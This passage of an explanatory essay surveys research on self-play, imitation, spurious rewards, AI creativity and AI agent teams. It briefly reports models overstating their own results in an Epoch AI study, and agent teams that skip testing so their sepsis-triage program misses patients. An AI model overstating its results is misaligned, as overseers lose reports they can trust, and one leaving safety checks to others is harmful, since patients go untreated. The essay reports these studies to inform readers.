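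The researchers therefore rewarded their program, Diplodocus, for winning but penalized it for straying too far from how people play. Two versions ranked first and third in a 200-game tournament with human players, including experts. A later program, Cicero, added a language model to negotiate in English and reached human-level play in the full game.

Human data helped these programs fit in with people, which is different from making them more intelligent. DORA's conventions worked very well among copies of DORA. The programs being compared also differed in more than their data. But if social intelligence includes getting along with humans, programs cannot learn all of it by competing with each other, because human conventions are partly arbitrary and have to be learned from humans.

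### What self-play adds after pretraining

Liu and colleagues' experiment with three simple games is one of the best tests of what competition adds to a model already trained on a lot of text. They trained several models besides the small Qwen model. The table gives average scores on eight reasoning tests. The imitation column shows scores for models trained to copy 25,000 winning games instead of playing.

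| Model | Before | Imitation | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 39.5% | 46.1% | 49.6% |
| OctoThinker-8B | 25.8% | 27.0% | 33.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.9% | 25.0% | 25.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4% | 58.3% | 61.8% |

Self-play beat imitation in every case, but how much a model gained depended heavily on its earlier training. OctoThinker, a Llama model with extra training on mathematical text, gained 8 points, while Llama gained 2. The Llama version had also been trained to follow instructions, so the mathematical training may not fully explain the difference. The DeepSeek model, which already had strong reasoning training, gained little.

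In another comparison, a model trained to follow instructions did almost as well as one trained by self-play. Liu and colleagues tested versions of the smaller Qwen model against Gemini 2.0 Flash on six games. Self-play raised the model's average win rate from 19% to 60%. The version that Qwen's developers had trained to follow instructions, without this self-play, reached 58%.

Better test scores after self-play don't prove that the opponent taught the model anything, because training with random rewards can also raise scores. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that an older model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, gained 21.4 points on a standard mathematics test after training with rewards unrelated to whether its answers were right, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards.

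Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that the model had memorized the test. When they showed it the first 60% of each problem, it reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. On problems published later, both scored zero. Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems, and on these only correct rewards produced steady improvement. *Checking the Checkers* lists two other explanations and leaves the question open. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), for example, proposes that random rewards can make a model's existing abilities more usable.

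These doubts apply only partly to Liu and colleagues' results. Their DeepSeek model, which was built on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, gained only 1.4 points from self-play, and other models gained more. As a check, they also trained a model against an opponent that moved at random, and the model did not improve. But their tests included the one that Qwen2.5 had partly memorized, so a repeat on newly written problems would be more convincing.

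Imitation appears much more effective in a more recent study. In *GameSmith*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to invent 26 new families of games. Copying a larger model's play in these games raised a small Qwen model's average on 13 reasoning tests from 45.5 to 62.5. Self-play then added 2.4 points. Copying the larger model's reasoning on material unrelated to games raised the average to 60.8, almost as high as copying its play did. Self-play had less room to help because it came second. Still, most of the improvement came from learning from a more capable model, as one would expect if skilled teachers matter more than rivals.

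Self-play has not given language models an endless supply of challenges so far either. In one variant, a model writes problems for another to solve, and both improve together. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) reports that in existing methods the problems get worse over time and learning levels off. *Survive or Collapse* (2026) found that training collapsed irreversibly when the researchers stopped filtering the problems added to the training data, however they designed the reward. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) reports that long conversations between models drift toward the same few states, whatever the original topic. The gains that Liu and colleagues reported also began to flatten with longer training.

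### New ideas from old data

Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues argue that pretraining has a limit that more text won't remove. They imagine an algorithm trained on everything people knew before the double-slit experiment, which helped give rise to quantum physics. Nothing in that data would have let the algorithm predict the result. They conclude that "assimilation does not imply creation." Having the model generate more text is not enough either, because a model that trains carelessly on its own output gradually loses the rare cases.

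By 2026, AI systems had clearly created something new. About 10,000 of OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026). Such a system is hard to describe as only passing on culture. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge, which OpenAI denies seeing. Even if he is right, the agents produced a proof that nobody had written down.

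However, the proof does not refute the double-slit argument. Agents can solve a mathematical problem by reasoning from its assumptions and check the answer by computer, but reasoning could not have replaced the experiment with light. Each failed attempt also gave the agents new information, so they were not limited to a fixed set of texts. This is close to what Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues recommend, although it does not show that the agents needed to compete.

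AI has done worse at inventing methods that can only be judged by experiment. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent an AI training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. They could run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results. Two newer models, which already knew of the human method, did better but did not fully solve the task.

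The two results fit the idea that models create more easily where they can check each step. They don't show what models learn from text alone, because all these models also went through reinforcement learning after pretraining. To find out, researchers would have to test a model on the same problem before and after reinforcement learning, and compare training with and without rivals.

### Teams in which nobody checks

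A model might inherit people's social failings along with their skills. People are less likely to help in an emergency when others are present, because each can assume that someone else will act. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) reports something similar in teams of AI agents.

In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions asked them to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both. In some runs a single agent did the work, and in others a manager agent divided it among eight programmer agents, all using the same model. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage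 points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was only about 1 to 5 points for the two weakest models.

Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice that it missed patients, and try to fix it. Across all five models, the single agent's advantage was 24 points, but it shrank to 4 points after Srinivasan and colleagues controlled for these three behaviors. In a second task, recommending news articles, the same behaviors accounted for only 16% of the gap. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap in that task, so greater ability did not consistently make teams better or worse.

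Having the agents review each other's work did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to write down the safety goals and make one agent responsible for the whole system, with permission to change any part of it.

To explain this behavior, Srinivasan and colleagues point to training that teaches models to follow instructions closely. An agent assigned one part of a program may leave the other parts alone because it has learned to stay within its task. The researchers also cite work on bystanders and on the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster, without claiming that the agents learned the behavior from human writing. Inheritance from text is also possible, but the experiment did not vary the text the models were trained on. All five were Claude models, so it is unclear how far the pattern extends to others.
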